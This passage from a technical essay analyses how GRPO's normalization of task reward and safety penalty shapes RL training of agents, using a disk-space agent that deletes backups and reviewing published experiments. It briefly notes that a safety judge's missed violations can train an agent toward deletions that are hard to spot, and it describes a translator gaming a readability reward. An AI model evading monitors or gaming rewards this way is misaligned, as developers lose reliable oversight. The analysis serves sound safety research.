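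When a group contains a violator, its observed violation rate is 12.5%, more than twelve times the true rate, q, of 1%. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyzes this kind of overestimate for success rates on hard prompts. Standardizing with the true rate would give the violator a score of −9.95. The group's own statistics give it −2.65, which is large compared with the safe rollouts' +0.38 but small for an event this rare.

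Groups without violators can still change the violation rate as a side effect. *F-GRPO* (2026) shows that when a group contains no samples of a rare kind of correct answer, the update can make that kind of answer less likely. Rare violations can also go unsampled. If task rewards differ within a group that has no violations, training reinforces whatever the successful rollouts did, which may make violations more or less likely.

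### When the safety judge is wrong

The checker in the disk-space example compares files, so it rarely makes mistakes. Many rules need a judge, often another language model, that reads the rollout and decides whether the agent broke them. GRPO treats a mistaken verdict the same as a correct one. If the judge wrongly flags one of eight clean rollouts, that rollout and every sensible command in it get −2.65. Without the division by the standard deviation, they would get −0.44 at λ = 0.5.

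Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of clean rollouts, and the agent has stopped touching the backups. About 15% of its groups of eight will then contain at least one false alarm. GRPO standardizes the verdicts it receives, so these groups produce nonzero values. Standardizing the *expected* verdicts would give zero everywhere, because they are the same for every rollout. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) makes this distinction in its analysis of corrupted rewards, where the average of the normalized advantages generally differs from the result of averaging the rewards before normalizing.

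If false alarms are random, they cancel out over many groups and only add noise. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that group-normalized training under a noisy verifier moves in the right direction on average as long as J is positive. For a safety judge, J is the share of violations it flags minus the share of safe rollouts it flags. A judge that catches every violation and flags 2% of safe rollouts has a J of 0.98, but if only 1% of rollouts are violations, about two thirds of the rollouts it flags are safe.

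False alarms also reduce the effective penalty for real violations. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that random errors shrink the update of Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, by the same factor J. In ordinary GRPO, they have a second effect through the standard deviation. In the example, false alarms raise the observed violation rate from 1% to about 3%, which lowers the effective penalty for a real violation in very large groups from 10.05 to 5.76. The penalty falls much less in groups of eight, where the group size already caps it near 2.65.

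The judge's systematic errors don't cancel out. If it flags every rollout that lists the contents of the backups folder, even just to measure its size, the agent learns not to look there. If all eight rollouts delete archives and the judge misses one, that rollout gets +2.65, and training strongly reinforces whatever made the deletion hard to spot.

Several methods correct for known error rates, though their experiments concern the correctness of answers rather than safety violations. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes GRPO training on mathematics problems with a verifier that accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of right ones. Two corrections brought the average score on six benchmarks close to that of training with clean rewards. One of them subtracts a constant from each verdict and divides by another, but standardizing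 the rewards within the group afterwards undoes this correction. *Noise-corrected GRPO* likewise reports that correcting the rewards is not enough for ordinary GRPO, and adds a correction for the variance. It reports gains of up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in code. Such methods correct the average update, but they can't identify which rollouts were flagged by mistake.

### Noise on prompts with little variance

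Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, prove a more general result about noise in the training of multi-turn agents. They ask how far the update computed from G rollouts typically lies from the update that infinitely many rollouts would give. Under GRPO, the average squared error is at least

(1/G) × (v/V) × L

Here V is the variance of the observed reward on the prompt, v is the part of V due to noise, and L is the average squared length of the directions that make individual rollouts more likely. When v is fixed, the bound rises as V falls. Wang, Gui and colleagues conclude that GRPO's division makes updates disproportionately noisy on prompts with little reward variance.

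The proof assumes that each observed reward is a fixed value for that rollout plus noise that averages zero, and that the noise has the same variance for every rollout on the prompt. A safety judge's noise has equal variance across rollouts only in special cases, such as when the judge misses violations as often as it raises false alarms. The proof also divides by the prompt's true standard deviation instead of the estimate from the group.

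Because V includes v, the ratio v/V can't exceed 1. It reaches 1 when all the differences in reward are noise, as on the server where the agent never violates and the judge raises occasional false alarms. The division enlarges the true signal and the noise by the same factor, so a single prompt's signal-to-noise ratio doesn't change. The harm comes when training combines prompts, because a prompt whose scores differ mainly because of noise gets more weight relative to the others.

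No experiment in *RAGEN-2* tests this bound directly. In the closest measurement, Wang, Gui and colleagues sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and found that the task reward contributed more to the update as variance increased. They call its contribution for the lowest-variance prompts "substantial" in one place but say in another that it nearly vanishes. The KL penalty and a similar term that encourages varied outputs contributed about the same amount in every group, so they dominated the update where rewards hardly differed.

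They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, in four runs, each on a different quartile of the prompts ranked by variance. The success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%, from the highest-variance quartile to the lowest. This supports the view that low-variance prompts are less useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the division.

Their comparison of GRPO with Dr. GRPO is a closer test, with mixed results. If dividing by the standard deviation amplifies noise, discarding low-variance prompts should help GRPO more than Dr. GRPO, which omits that division. On Sokoban, discarding them raised GRPO's best success rate by 9.0 percentage points and lowered Dr. GRPO's by 0.4. On FrozenLake, a navigation task with slippery ground, it lowered GRPO's by 3.0 points and raised Dr. GRPO's by 0.6. Without any filtering, GRPO reached 70.9% on FrozenLake and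 Dr. GRPO only 23.2%, so removing the division didn't improve results there.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) has clearer evidence against the division. On a task where models predict the probability of chance outcomes, those trained with ordinary GRPO became extremely overconfident, while those trained without the division stayed well calibrated. Neither paper's experiments include a safety penalty.

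Filtering by reward variance, the remedy that *RAGEN-2* proposes, could weaken a safety penalty. At λ = 0.5, a group of eight successful rollouts, one of which violates the rule, has a score variance of 0.027. The variance is 0.25 for a group in which half the rollouts succeed and none violates the rule. A filter that keeps the highest-variance groups would tend to discard the first group, although only that group has information about the rule.

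## What does normalizing reward and cost separately do?

Joint normalization divides the task reward and the penalty by one shared number, σ_S. On the server where every rollout succeeded (group B), that number is proportional to λ, so the penalty weight cancels out. Separate normalization gives reward and cost a divisor each. Within every group it takes three steps:

1. Subtract the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward and divide by σ_R. The result is the standardized reward, Z_R.
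2. Do the same with the cost, dividing by σ_C, to get Z_C.
3. Combine the two using the penalty weight: A = Z_R − λZ_C.

GDPO, the version Liu and colleagues propose, adds a fourth step called batch normalization. It pools the advantages of all the groups in a training batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation.

If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, Z_R is zero (the constant ε in the denominator prevents division by zero), and the cost alone determines the advantages. Z_C is also zero when none of the rollouts commits a violation or all of them do.

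### The three servers again

Group A had four successes, one of which deleted backups. In group B all eight rollouts succeeded and one deleted backups. In group C the only success came from deleting backups. With λ = 0.5, the first three steps give these advantages:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success | +1.19 | +0.19 | (none) |
| Violating success | −0.32 | −1.32 | +1.32 |
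| Failure | −0.81 | (none) | −0.19 |
| Violating success under joint normalization | +0.13 | −2.65 | +2.65 |

Half the rollouts in group A succeeded, including the violator, so the violator's Z_R is +1.00. It was the only rollout with a violation, so its Z_C is 0.875 / 0.331 = 2.65. Its advantage is 1.00 − 0.5 × 2.65 = −0.32.

With separate normalization, the penalty lowers the violator's advantage by 1.32 in all three groups, from +1.00 to −0.32 in A, from 0 to −1.32 in B and from +2.65 to +1.32 in C. Under joint normalization, the same penalty lowered it by 0.87 in A, 2.65 in B and 0 in C. The size of the penalty term now depends on λ and the number of violators in the group, and no longer on how many rollouts succeed.

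The developer also regains some control in the two extreme groups. In group B, halving λ halves the penalty, so a false alarm from an unreliable judge lowers an innocent rollout's advantage by 1.32 instead of 2.65. In group C, the violator's advantage is 2.65 × (1 − λ), which falls to +0.26 at λ = 0.9, zero at λ = 1 and below zero after that. When no other rollout succeeds, a weight below 1 means that the success counts for more than the violation, so at λ = 0.5 training still encourages the agent to delete backups on this server.

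Group A is harder to judge. Joint normalization and a mean-only advantage both reinforce the successful rollout that commits a violation, because it scores slightly above the group's mean. Separate normalization makes that rollout less likely. A developer may well prefer this result, but it doesn't follow from the chosen weight of 0.5 per event.

### Three versions and their scale

MO-GRPO (Ichihara et al., 2025), GDPO (January 2026) and Constrained GRPO (Girgis et al., February 2026) all standardize each reward and cost component within the group before adding them. They differ in how they set the weights and how they keep the sum from growing as components are added. The sum of K uncorrelated standardized components has a standard deviation of √K, so without a correction, each extra safety rule would make the updates larger.

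MO-GRPO adds the standardized rewards without weighting them, so a cost enters with a weight of 1 per standard deviation. Multiplying the cost by λ beforehand has no effect, because σ_C scales by the same factor. Ichihara and colleagues' sample code for two rewards divides the sum by √2, which gives it a standard deviation of 1 if the rewards are uncorrelated.

Constrained GRPO puts weights on the reward and on every cost, and makes them add up to 1. A λ of 0.5 corresponds to weights of 2/3 for the reward and 1/3 for the cost. Raising the weight of one rule therefore lowers all the others, including the weight of the task reward. (Training sets these weights itself to meet a limit on violations.)

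GDPO applies fixed weights to the standardized rewards and controls the scale with batch normalization. For a batch made up of just groups A, B and C, the pooled standard deviation at λ = 0.5 is 0.676. The violators' advantages then compare as follows:

| Method | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 3 at λ = 0.5 | −0.32 | −1.32 | +1.32 |
| MO-GRPO, with the division by √2 | −1.16 | −1.87 | 0 |
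| Constrained GRPO, weights 2/3 and 1/3 | −0.22 | −0.88 | +0.88 |
| GDPO, batch of these three groups | −0.48 | −1.96 | +1.96 |

The rows for Constrained GRPO and GDPO are multiples of the first row. MO-GRPO differs because its weight is fixed at 1. In group C, the standardized reward and cost are identical, so at that weight they cancel and the group contributes nothing to training.

Subtracting the batch mean in GDPO changes nothing in these examples, since the advantages in each group already sum to zero. GDPO also divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, which changes their scale but not their signs, the ranking of rollouts or the exchange rate between success and violations. Liu and colleagues introduced this step to keep the scale stable as the number of rewards grows, and report that runs without it occasionally failed to converge.

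However, the common divisor depends on λ, and late in training this can bring back part of the original problem. Suppose a batch has 64 groups on tasks that the agent now always solves, and one rollout violates in each of four groups. All the variation in the batch comes from the penalty, so the pooled standard deviation is λ × √(4/64), or λ/4, and each violator gets −2.65λ / (λ/4) = −10.6, whatever the value of λ. That is four times the largest penalty possible under joint normalization.

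The effect fades if the batch has enough variation in task reward. If 32 of the 60 groups without a violation still contain both successes and failures, the pooled standard deviation at λ = 0.5 is 0.72. A violator then gets an advantage of −1.84, compared with only −0.19 at λ = 0.05. So in GDPO the penalty weight still controls the size of the penalty as long as the agent fails some of its tasks. The ε that Liu and colleagues add to the batch divisor doesn't prevent the effect, because it only matters when the whole batch has almost no variation.

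### The exchange rate still moves

Under separate normalization a success is worth 1/σ_R and a violation costs λ/σ_C, so the conversion from a weight per standard deviation applies:

exchange rate per event = λσ_R / σ_C

In group A this rate is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.331 = 0.76, about 50% higher than the developer's 0.5, which is why the violating success ended up with a negative advantage. Separate normalization makes the rate depend on the group's mix of outcomes, whereas joint normalization would keep it at 0.5 in every group. The next table gives σ_R/σ_C, the factor that converts λ to this rate, for a group of eight.

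| | 1 violator | 2 violators | 4 violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 success | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 2 successes | 1.31 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 4 successes | 1.51 | 1.15 | 1.00 |

(For 0/1 outcomes, seven successes give the same spread as one, and six the same as two. The same goes for violators.)

As an agent becomes safer on a task that it solves half the time, it moves from right to left along the bottom row. The exchange rate rises from λ with four violators in eight to 1.51λ with one, so the penalty per violation gets stricter as violations become rarer. The rate happens to equal the developer's intended λ in the top left and bottom right corners.

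The number of rollouts, G, also limits how far the exchange rate can drift. The largest possible factor is G / (2√(G − 1)), which occurs when half the rollouts succeed and one violates, and the smallest is its inverse. The range is 0.66 to 1.51 for G = 8 and 0.25 to 4.03 for G = 64. Sampling more rollouts to get better estimates therefore also allows the exchange rate to vary more between tasks.

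Across tasks, the relevant quantities are σ_R on the task where the successes occur and σ_C on the task where the violations occur. In the earlier batch of one group like A and one like B, a habit of deleting archives raised the violation rate by 10 percentage points on both tasks and the success rate by x points on the harder one. It broke even at x = 10 by the plain scores and at x = 19 under joint normalization. Under separate normalization a success on the harder task is worth 1 / 0.5 = 2 and a violation on either task costs 0.5 / 0.331 = 1.51, so the habit breaks even when

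2x = 1.51 × (10 + 10)

which gives x = 15. This is closer to what the developer asked for, but still off by half. The penalty no longer depends on task difficulty, but the credit for a success does, because it is still 1/σ_R. The difficulty bias that GRPO has with a single reward stays in place.

Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that separate normalization doesn't exactly preserve the original objective, which applies the weights to unstandardized rewards and costs. They argue that it makes the learning signal more stable. With joint normalization, changing one rule's weight changes σ_S, which changes how strongly the reward and every other rule affect training. With separate normalization, σ_R and σ_C don't depend on the weights. If the speed bonus that diluted the penalty in group A were added as another standardized component, the penalty term would stay at 1.51 per violation. Batch normalization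 would then shrink all the terms by the same factor.

### When the ranking reverses

A shifting exchange rate between reward and cost can also change which of two rollouts ranks higher in training. Suppose the developer sets λ = 1.2 so that a destructive success scores lower than a harmless failure. The agent then makes eight attempts to free space on a server. One succeeds by deleting backups, three delete backups and still fail, and four fail without deleting any.

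| Outcome | Rollouts | Combined score | Joint normalization | Separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frees the space, deletes backups | 1 | −0.2 | +0.49 | +1.45 |
| Fails, backups intact | 4 | 0 | +0.84 | +0.82 |
| Fails, deletes backups | 3 | −1.2 | −1.28 | −1.58 |

Success is rare in this group, so it raises a rollout's advantage by 1 / 0.331 = 3.02, while violations are common, so each lowers it by only 1.2 / 0.5 = 2.4. The exchange rate is 0.66 × 1.2 = 0.79, which is below 1, so the destructive success gets the highest advantage. Joint normalization also gives it a positive advantage, since three worse rollouts pull down the mean, but keeps it below the harmless failures.

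The opposite can happen too. At λ = 0.8, a destructive success scores 0.2 and a harmless failure scores 0, but in a group like A, separate normalization gives the destructive success an advantage of −1.12 and the harmless failures −0.70.

In groups of eight, when λ is between 0.66 and 1.51, the mix of rollouts determines whether a harmless failure ranks above a destructive success. Ranking harmless failures higher in every group requires λ above 1.51, or above 4.03 with 64 rollouts per group. Under joint normalization, any λ above 1 is enough.

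Ichihara and colleagues give a small example of such a reversal and present it as a strength. Three outputs get 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 from one reward and 0.15, 0.13 and 0.05 from another. The sums are 0.25, 0.63 and 0.95, so the third output is best by a wide margin. After each reward is standardized separately, the totals are −0.30, +0.46 and −0.16, and the second output scores highest. The second reward varies by only 0.1 across the outputs, while the first varies by 0.8.

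Whether this is an improvement depends on what the rewards measure. If the second reward is a quality score that happens to use a narrow range, equalizing the two makes sense. If both count events whose relative weights the developer has already chosen, equalizing them overrides that choice. *MO-GRPO* claims in its abstract that the method preserves the order of preferences. This means that the method's ranking stays the same when the units of a reward change. That ranking may still differ from the ranking by summed rewards.

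### The collapse argument

Liu and colleagues give a different reason for separate normalization. They observe that GRPO assigns the same advantages to groups with quite different rewards, which they call a collapse of the reward signal. In their example, a group has two rollouts, each scored on two rewards that are either 0 or 1, so each rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives the rollouts advantages of −1 and +1. It gives the same advantages if the totals are 0 and 2, although the better rollout then earned both rewards. Separate normalization gives −2 and +2 in the second case, which they consider more appropriate.

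The disk-space agent shows the same pattern. The next table pairs rollouts at λ = 0.5 and lists the advantage of the first rollout in each pair; the second rollout's advantage is the negative of that number.

| Pair of rollouts | Joint | Separate | Mean-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success, clean failure | +1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Clean success, destructive success | +1 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| Clean success, destructive failure | +1 | +1.5 | +0.75 |
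| Destructive success, clean failure | +1 | +0.5 | +0.25 |

Joint normalization reduces every comparison to a win or a loss, while separate normalization preserves the margin by which one rollout beats the other. But the last two columns differ only by a factor of two, because any 0/1 component that varies within a group of two has a standard deviation of 0.5, and dividing by it doubles the mean-only advantage. The illustration therefore supports dropping the standard deviation as much as it supports GDPO.

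Liu and colleagues notice this and move to larger groups. They count how many different sets of advantages each method can produce as the number of rollouts or rewards increases. GDPO produces far more than GRPO, while the mean-only version produces only slightly more than GRPO. In their example with three rollouts, the first reward is (1, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 1). Every total is 1, so GRPO returns zeros. They write that GDPO would return nonzero advantages, but with equal weights it also returns zeros, because the second standardized reward is the exact negative of the first.

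Having more distinct values is also weak evidence of a better signal, because it matters what the extra values encode. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain what they encode, with a proof about rollouts that joint normalization can't tell apart because they have the same weighted total. The second half of the proof shows that, with the other rollouts held fixed, separate normalization makes the advantage a sum of terms, each depending on only one reward. Each reward has its own divisor, so shifting points from one reward to another usually changes the sum even if the weighted total stays the same.

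Ye and colleagues see this as finer information about trade-offs, but the information depends on how common successes and violations are in the group. With λ = 1 in the disk-space example, a destructive success and a harmless failure both score 0, which means the developer is indifferent between them. In a group with four successes and one violation, as in A, separate normalization gives the destructive success −1.65 and the harmless failures −0.62. In a group with one success and four violations, it gives the destructive success +1.65 and the harmless failures +0.62.

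The method does distinguish the two outcomes, but it ranks one higher in the first group and the other higher in the second, depending on which event is rarer among the eight rollouts. Favoring whatever is rare in the group may be a sensible default for rewards such as fluency and accuracy, where nobody has decided how much one is worth relative to the other. But when a developer has set that trade-off and the two outcomes tie under it, the method still breaks the tie by rarity, which is unrelated to the trade-off.

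### Equal influence

*MO-GRPO* offers a more direct account of what separate normalization achieves. Ichihara and colleagues derive how strongly the final advantage correlates with each of the K rewards when all have equal weight:

Corr(R_i, A) = (1 + a_i) / √(K + b)

Here a_i is the sum of the correlations between reward i and each of the others, and b is the sum of a_i over all K rewards. The formula contains no standard deviations, so varying more widely doesn't raise a reward's correlation with the combined advantage. If the rewards are uncorrelated, a_i and b are zero and each reward's correlation with the combined advantage is 1/√K. In the paper's example, with standard deviations of 1 and 5, both correlations are 0.71, compared with 0.20 and 0.98 under joint normalization.

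With two rewards, each always has the same correlation with the advantage. With three or more, these correlations are equal only if each reward is correlated with the others to the same degree. Suppose two checkers monitor the backups folder and always agree, and neither verdict is correlated with task success. Each checker's penalty then has a correlation of 2/√5 = 0.89 with the advantage, while the task reward has a correlation of only 0.45. Separate normalization doesn't correct for two costs measuring the same thing, so a developer who splits one rule into overlapping checks raises its total weight.

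Once the developer adds a weight, the task reward and the penalty no longer have equal influence, by design. In group A with λ = 0.5, the advantage has a correlation of 0.87 with the task reward and 0.13 with the penalty, compared with 0.94 and −0.05 under joint normalization. The change from −0.05 to 0.13 reflects the same shift that moved the violator's advantage from +0.13 to −0.32.

### What rescaling invariance costs

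Ichihara and colleagues also prove that multiplying a reward by any positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves MO-GRPO's advantages unchanged. The reason is the same as for GRPO with a single reward, but applied to each reward separately. This is convenient when combining rewards with different ranges. They recommend the method for reward models whose scale is unclear or differs between inputs.

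They also prove that GRPO lacks this property. If one output is better on the first reward and another is better on the second, scaling up the second reward far enough reverses how GRPO ranks them. But when the second reward is a safety penalty, raising λ scales it up in exactly this way, so a per-event weight relies on the dependence on scale that they want to remove. Separate normalization therefore has to bring the weight back in step 3, in different units.

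The invariance applies within each group separately, so it also erases meaningful differences in scale between groups. A 0/1 cost has no such differences, but a graded cost can. Suppose the checker records the share of the archives that each rollout deleted. In one group, only one rollout deletes anything, and it deletes 1% of the archives. In another, only one rollout deletes anything, and it deletes them all. The costs and σ_C are both a hundred times as high in the second group, so the two violators get the same penalty term, −1.32 at λ = 0.5.

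Joint normalization preserves the difference between small and large violations in some groups. If the violator in group A deletes 1% of the archives, its combined score is 0.995 and its advantage is +0.99, compared with +0.13 if it deletes everything. Separate normalization gives it −0.32 in both cases. Joint normalization doesn't preserve the difference in group B, where the violator gets −2.65 however little it deletes.

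Severity does count when mild and grave violations occur in the same group, but then the mild ones may not be penalized at all. Suppose all eight rollouts succeed, one deletes 1% of the archives, another deletes all of them, and the rest delete nothing. The rollout that deletes everything gets −1.32. The one that deletes 1% gets +0.18, almost as much as the +0.19 for deleting nothing, because its cost is well below the group's average. The same 1% deletion would get −1.32 if it were the worst violation in the group.

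Batch normalization can't undo this, because the group's own σ_C has already removed the scale by then. ε also does little to keep tiny costs from being scaled up. If a judge scores harm from 0 to 1 and gives one rollout 0.001 and the other seven 0, σ_C is 0.00033. This is more than 300 times the ε of 0.000001 in the MO-GRPO code, so that rollout also gets −1.32.

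## Does separate normalization produce better models?

Separate normalization stops task difficulty from changing the size of the penalty, but it makes the exchange rate between task reward and penalty depend on how rare violations are. The formulas don't show which of these effects matters more in practice. Several teams have trained models with and without separate normalization, usually giving every reward the same weight. Separate normalization did better in most of these comparisons, but some are much more informative about safety penalties than others.

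### Noisy rewards and a robot arm

Ichihara and colleagues first tested MO-GRPO on a multi-armed bandit, a toy problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options ("arms") with unknown average payoffs. Their bandit had 50 arms, and each pull returned three rewards that measured the arm's quality, with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. They also subtracted a tenth of the first reward from the second, so the two partly conflicted. Over five random seeds, MO-GRPO found good arms faster than GRPO or Dr. GRPO, which learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all.

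This problem suits MO-GRPO unusually well. The same arm is best on all three rewards, so the agent only has to identify that arm and never has to trade one reward against another. The noisiest reward barely helps it do so. If the agent tries all arms equally often, differences in quality between arms give the summed reward a spread of 2.9 and noise gives it a spread of 9.1, a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.32. Standardizing each reward before adding them shrinks the noisy one and raises the ratio to about 2.3. Separate normalization is therefore a good way to combine measurements of the same thing that differ in precision, but a safety penalty and task success measure different things.

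In the next test, a simulated robot arm with two joints had to stay close to four targets at once. The four rewards use the same distance formula, so their plain sum is meaningful, and GRPO trains on that sum. MO-GRPO still reached a higher total per step, 1.48 against 1.29 for GRPO and 1.10 for Dr. GRPO. The best possible policy gets about 1.76. A different trade-off between the targets can't explain a higher total, so this would be a real improvement if it held up. But the standard deviations over five seeds are about 0.25, so the 0.19 difference between MO-GRPO and GRPO has a standard error of 0.16.

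When Ichihara and colleagues then raised the standard deviation of the first reward to 2, the totals were 1.40 for MO-GRPO and 1.14 for GRPO. The two methods did about equally well on the first target, and MO-GRPO did better on the other three. This fits the theory that GRPO neglects low-variance rewards, although the standard error with five seeds is still about 0.15.

### A translator that stopped writing Japanese

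The largest differences appeared in machine translation. Ichihara and colleagues trained three language models with about 3 billion parameters each to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The rewards were BLEURT, which measures translation accuracy, and jReadability, which measures how easy the Japanese is to read. jReadability varied more during training.

With Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO raised the readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. In one example, it returned a simplified English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability. The MO-GRPO model kept translating and slightly improved both scores, to 0.66 for BLEURT and 0.69 for readability.

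As an independent check, GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with the original model's. It preferred the MO-GRPO model's version in 68.8% of cases and the GRPO model's in 35.6%. MO-GRPO also had the highest win rate in the other four combinations of model and target language.

For translation into Chinese, Ichihara and colleagues also tried repairing the reward itself. They added a large penalty whenever a language detector judged the output not to be Chinese. The results for Llama were:

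| Method | Not Chinese, no penalty | Win rate, no penalty | Not Chinese, with penalty | Win rate, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.7% | 50.0% | 14.7% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% | 28.3% | 1.2% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

The penalty resembles a safety penalty, because it punishes a clear-cut violation that earns a higher score on another reward. Without it, MO-GRPO's win rate was 38.5 percentage points above GRPO's. With it, the gap was 2.5 points, and ordinary GRPO had cut the share of non-Chinese outputs to 1.2%. So when the developer could name the unwanted behavior and detect it, a large explicit penalty removed most of the advantage of separate normalization. (The same detector supplied the penalty and measured the result, so the 1.2% may be too favorable, but the win rates come from a different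 judge.)

The Dr. GRPO rows isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, because the version used for translation removes only that division and keeps the division by length. Without the language penalty, it produced even more non-Chinese text than GRPO. This agrees with the earlier result that high-variance rewards dominate a sum with or without division by the standard deviation.

In the last experiment, one reward came from a model that scores general answer quality and tends to prefer long answers, and the other favored answers close in length to a reference text. GRPO raised Qwen's quality score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO ended at 5.51 and 0.44, almost where the model had started, and the results for Llama were similar. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the best behavior when two important rewards conflict. But the scores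 may have barely changed because the two opposed rewards had equal standardized weights and largely canceled out, so the model learned little. A developer who would accept somewhat longer answers in exchange for better ones would prefer the GRPO model.

### Tool calls in the right format

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool use, a task closer to the work of an agent. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, sampling four rollouts per question. The correctness reward compared the model's tool calls with the right ones, and the format reward checked whether the output had the required structure. They tested the trained models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool calling, and averaged the scores over five training runs.

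| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Average accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| 1.5 billion | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion | Average accuracy | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| 3 billion | Correct format | 58.4% | 81.6% | 82.2% |

The format reward has a much narrower range than the correctness reward, so it has little influence under joint normalization. Separate normalization gives it more weight, which would explain GDPO's better formatting, but accuracy improved as well. Models trained without the standard deviation scored 29.3% with 0% correct formatting, so the benchmark evidently doesn't require the format. GDPO's accuracy gain therefore probably isn't just a by-product of better formatting.

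Liu and colleagues report these benchmark results as averages without a measure of spread, so the 0.6-point gain in format at 3 billion parameters is hard to judge. They do plot the spread of the training rewards. GDPO reached higher values on both rewards, but the number of steps it took to learn the format varied more from run to run.

Results on multi-turn conversations were also very poor, which the average accuracy doesn't show. GRPO scored 2.0% with the smaller model and 3.1% with the larger one, while GDPO scored 2.5% and 4.6%. Freeing disk space is a similar kind of task, because an agent has to run many commands in sequence and react to their output.

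### Mathematics with a length limit

Liu and colleagues trained three models on mathematics problems for 500 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem. An answer earned one point for being correct and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The next table shows the results on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, with accuracy first and the share of answers over the limit second.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
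|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |

GDPO made the smallest model's answers much shorter and left its AIME accuracy only slightly lower than before training. GRPO left it 6.3 points lower than GDPO did. Both methods lowered AIME accuracy in the two larger models. AIME has only 30 problems, so 6.3 points is about two problems, averaged over 16 attempts at each.

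Results on the other benchmarks are more mixed. Across five benchmarks and three models, GDPO had higher accuracy in ten comparisons, GRPO in four, and they tied in one. Five of GDPO's ten wins came with the smallest model, where it led on every benchmark. GDPO exceeded the length limit less often than GRPO in all fifteen comparisons.

Under separate normalization, the exchange rate between correctness and length varies from group to group, which could explain the better compliance with the length limit. Both rewards are 0 or 1, so with equal weights, one overlong answer always offsets one correct answer under joint normalization. In a group of 16 where half the answers are correct and one is too long, the standard deviation is 0.5 for correctness and 0.242 for length, so under separate normalization the overlong answer offsets 2.07 correct ones. GDPO therefore enforces the limit about twice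 as strictly in such a group, even though both methods use a weight of 1.

A stricter limit doesn't explain GDPO's higher accuracy, however. Instability in GRPO training may have contributed. With the smallest model, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps and its longest answers grew sharply, while GDPO continued to improve. If GRPO's best checkpoint came before the decline, comparing the methods at that point would give a smaller gap. GDPO's stability would still be useful to a developer who can't evaluate every checkpoint.

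### A third reward for code

Liu and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to write programs. In the two-reward version, the model earned one reward based on the share of tests its program passed, and another if it stayed within the length limit and the program passed every test. The three-reward version added a reward for programs that ran without compilation or runtime errors. Each cell gives GRPO's result first and GDPO's second, in percent.

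| Benchmark | Tests passed, two rewards | Tests passed, three rewards | Over the limit, three rewards | Programs with errors, three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 67.2 / 68.3 | 68.1 / 67.8 | 11.2 / 8.5 | 20.3 / 18.8 |
| CodeContests | 63.2 / 65.8 | 65.6 / 65.6 | 19.3 / 15.8 | 3.9 / 2.5 |
| Codeforces | 68.1 / 71.2 | 69.5 / 69.4 | 16.9 / 13.6 | 2.5 / 1.8 |
| Taco | 45.1 / 48.4 | 44.4 / 45.1 | 14.7 / 10.6 | 30.0 / 28.0 |

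With two rewards, GDPO passed more tests on every benchmark. With three, GDPO's programs had fewer errors and were less often too long, with almost no loss in the share of tests passed. This is a good result for a developer who treats errors and length as constraints.

The third reward, however, raised GRPO's pass rate on three of the four benchmarks and lowered GDPO's on all four, by 3.3 points on Taco. GDPO's pass rate may have fallen because, under separate normalization, the error reward counts as much as the tests in any group where it varies, even if only one program fails to run. A developer who adds safety rules one at a time might see task success decline gradually in the same way and would have to raise the weight of the task reward to compensate.

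### Changing only the order of the steps

The cleanest comparison comes from *Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026), which used an unusual kind of training: models practiced mathematics problems without being given the correct answers. One reward measured agreement, the share of the seven rollouts on a problem that gave the same final answer. The other measured self-certainty, or how confidently the model predicted each token. One ablation on a 1.5-billion-parameter model changed only whether the rewards were normalized separately or jointly.

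On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, separate normalization peaked at 73.0% accuracy and was still at 67.2% after 280 steps. Joint normalization peaked at 69.4% and fell to 46.5%. Joarder and colleagues also measured how strongly each reward affected the model's token probabilities. Under joint normalization, the self-certainty reward had 10 to 20 times as strong an effect as the agreement reward, while under separate normalization their effects were similar.

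This is direct evidence that an uncontrolled difference in scale can ruin training, but it is weaker evidence about training in which the developer has chosen the scale. Agreement lies between 0 and 1, while the range of self-certainty depends on the size of the model's vocabulary. Multiplying the agreement reward by a constant of 10 or 20 might have corrected much of the imbalance without separate normalization, but the ablation didn't include that variant.

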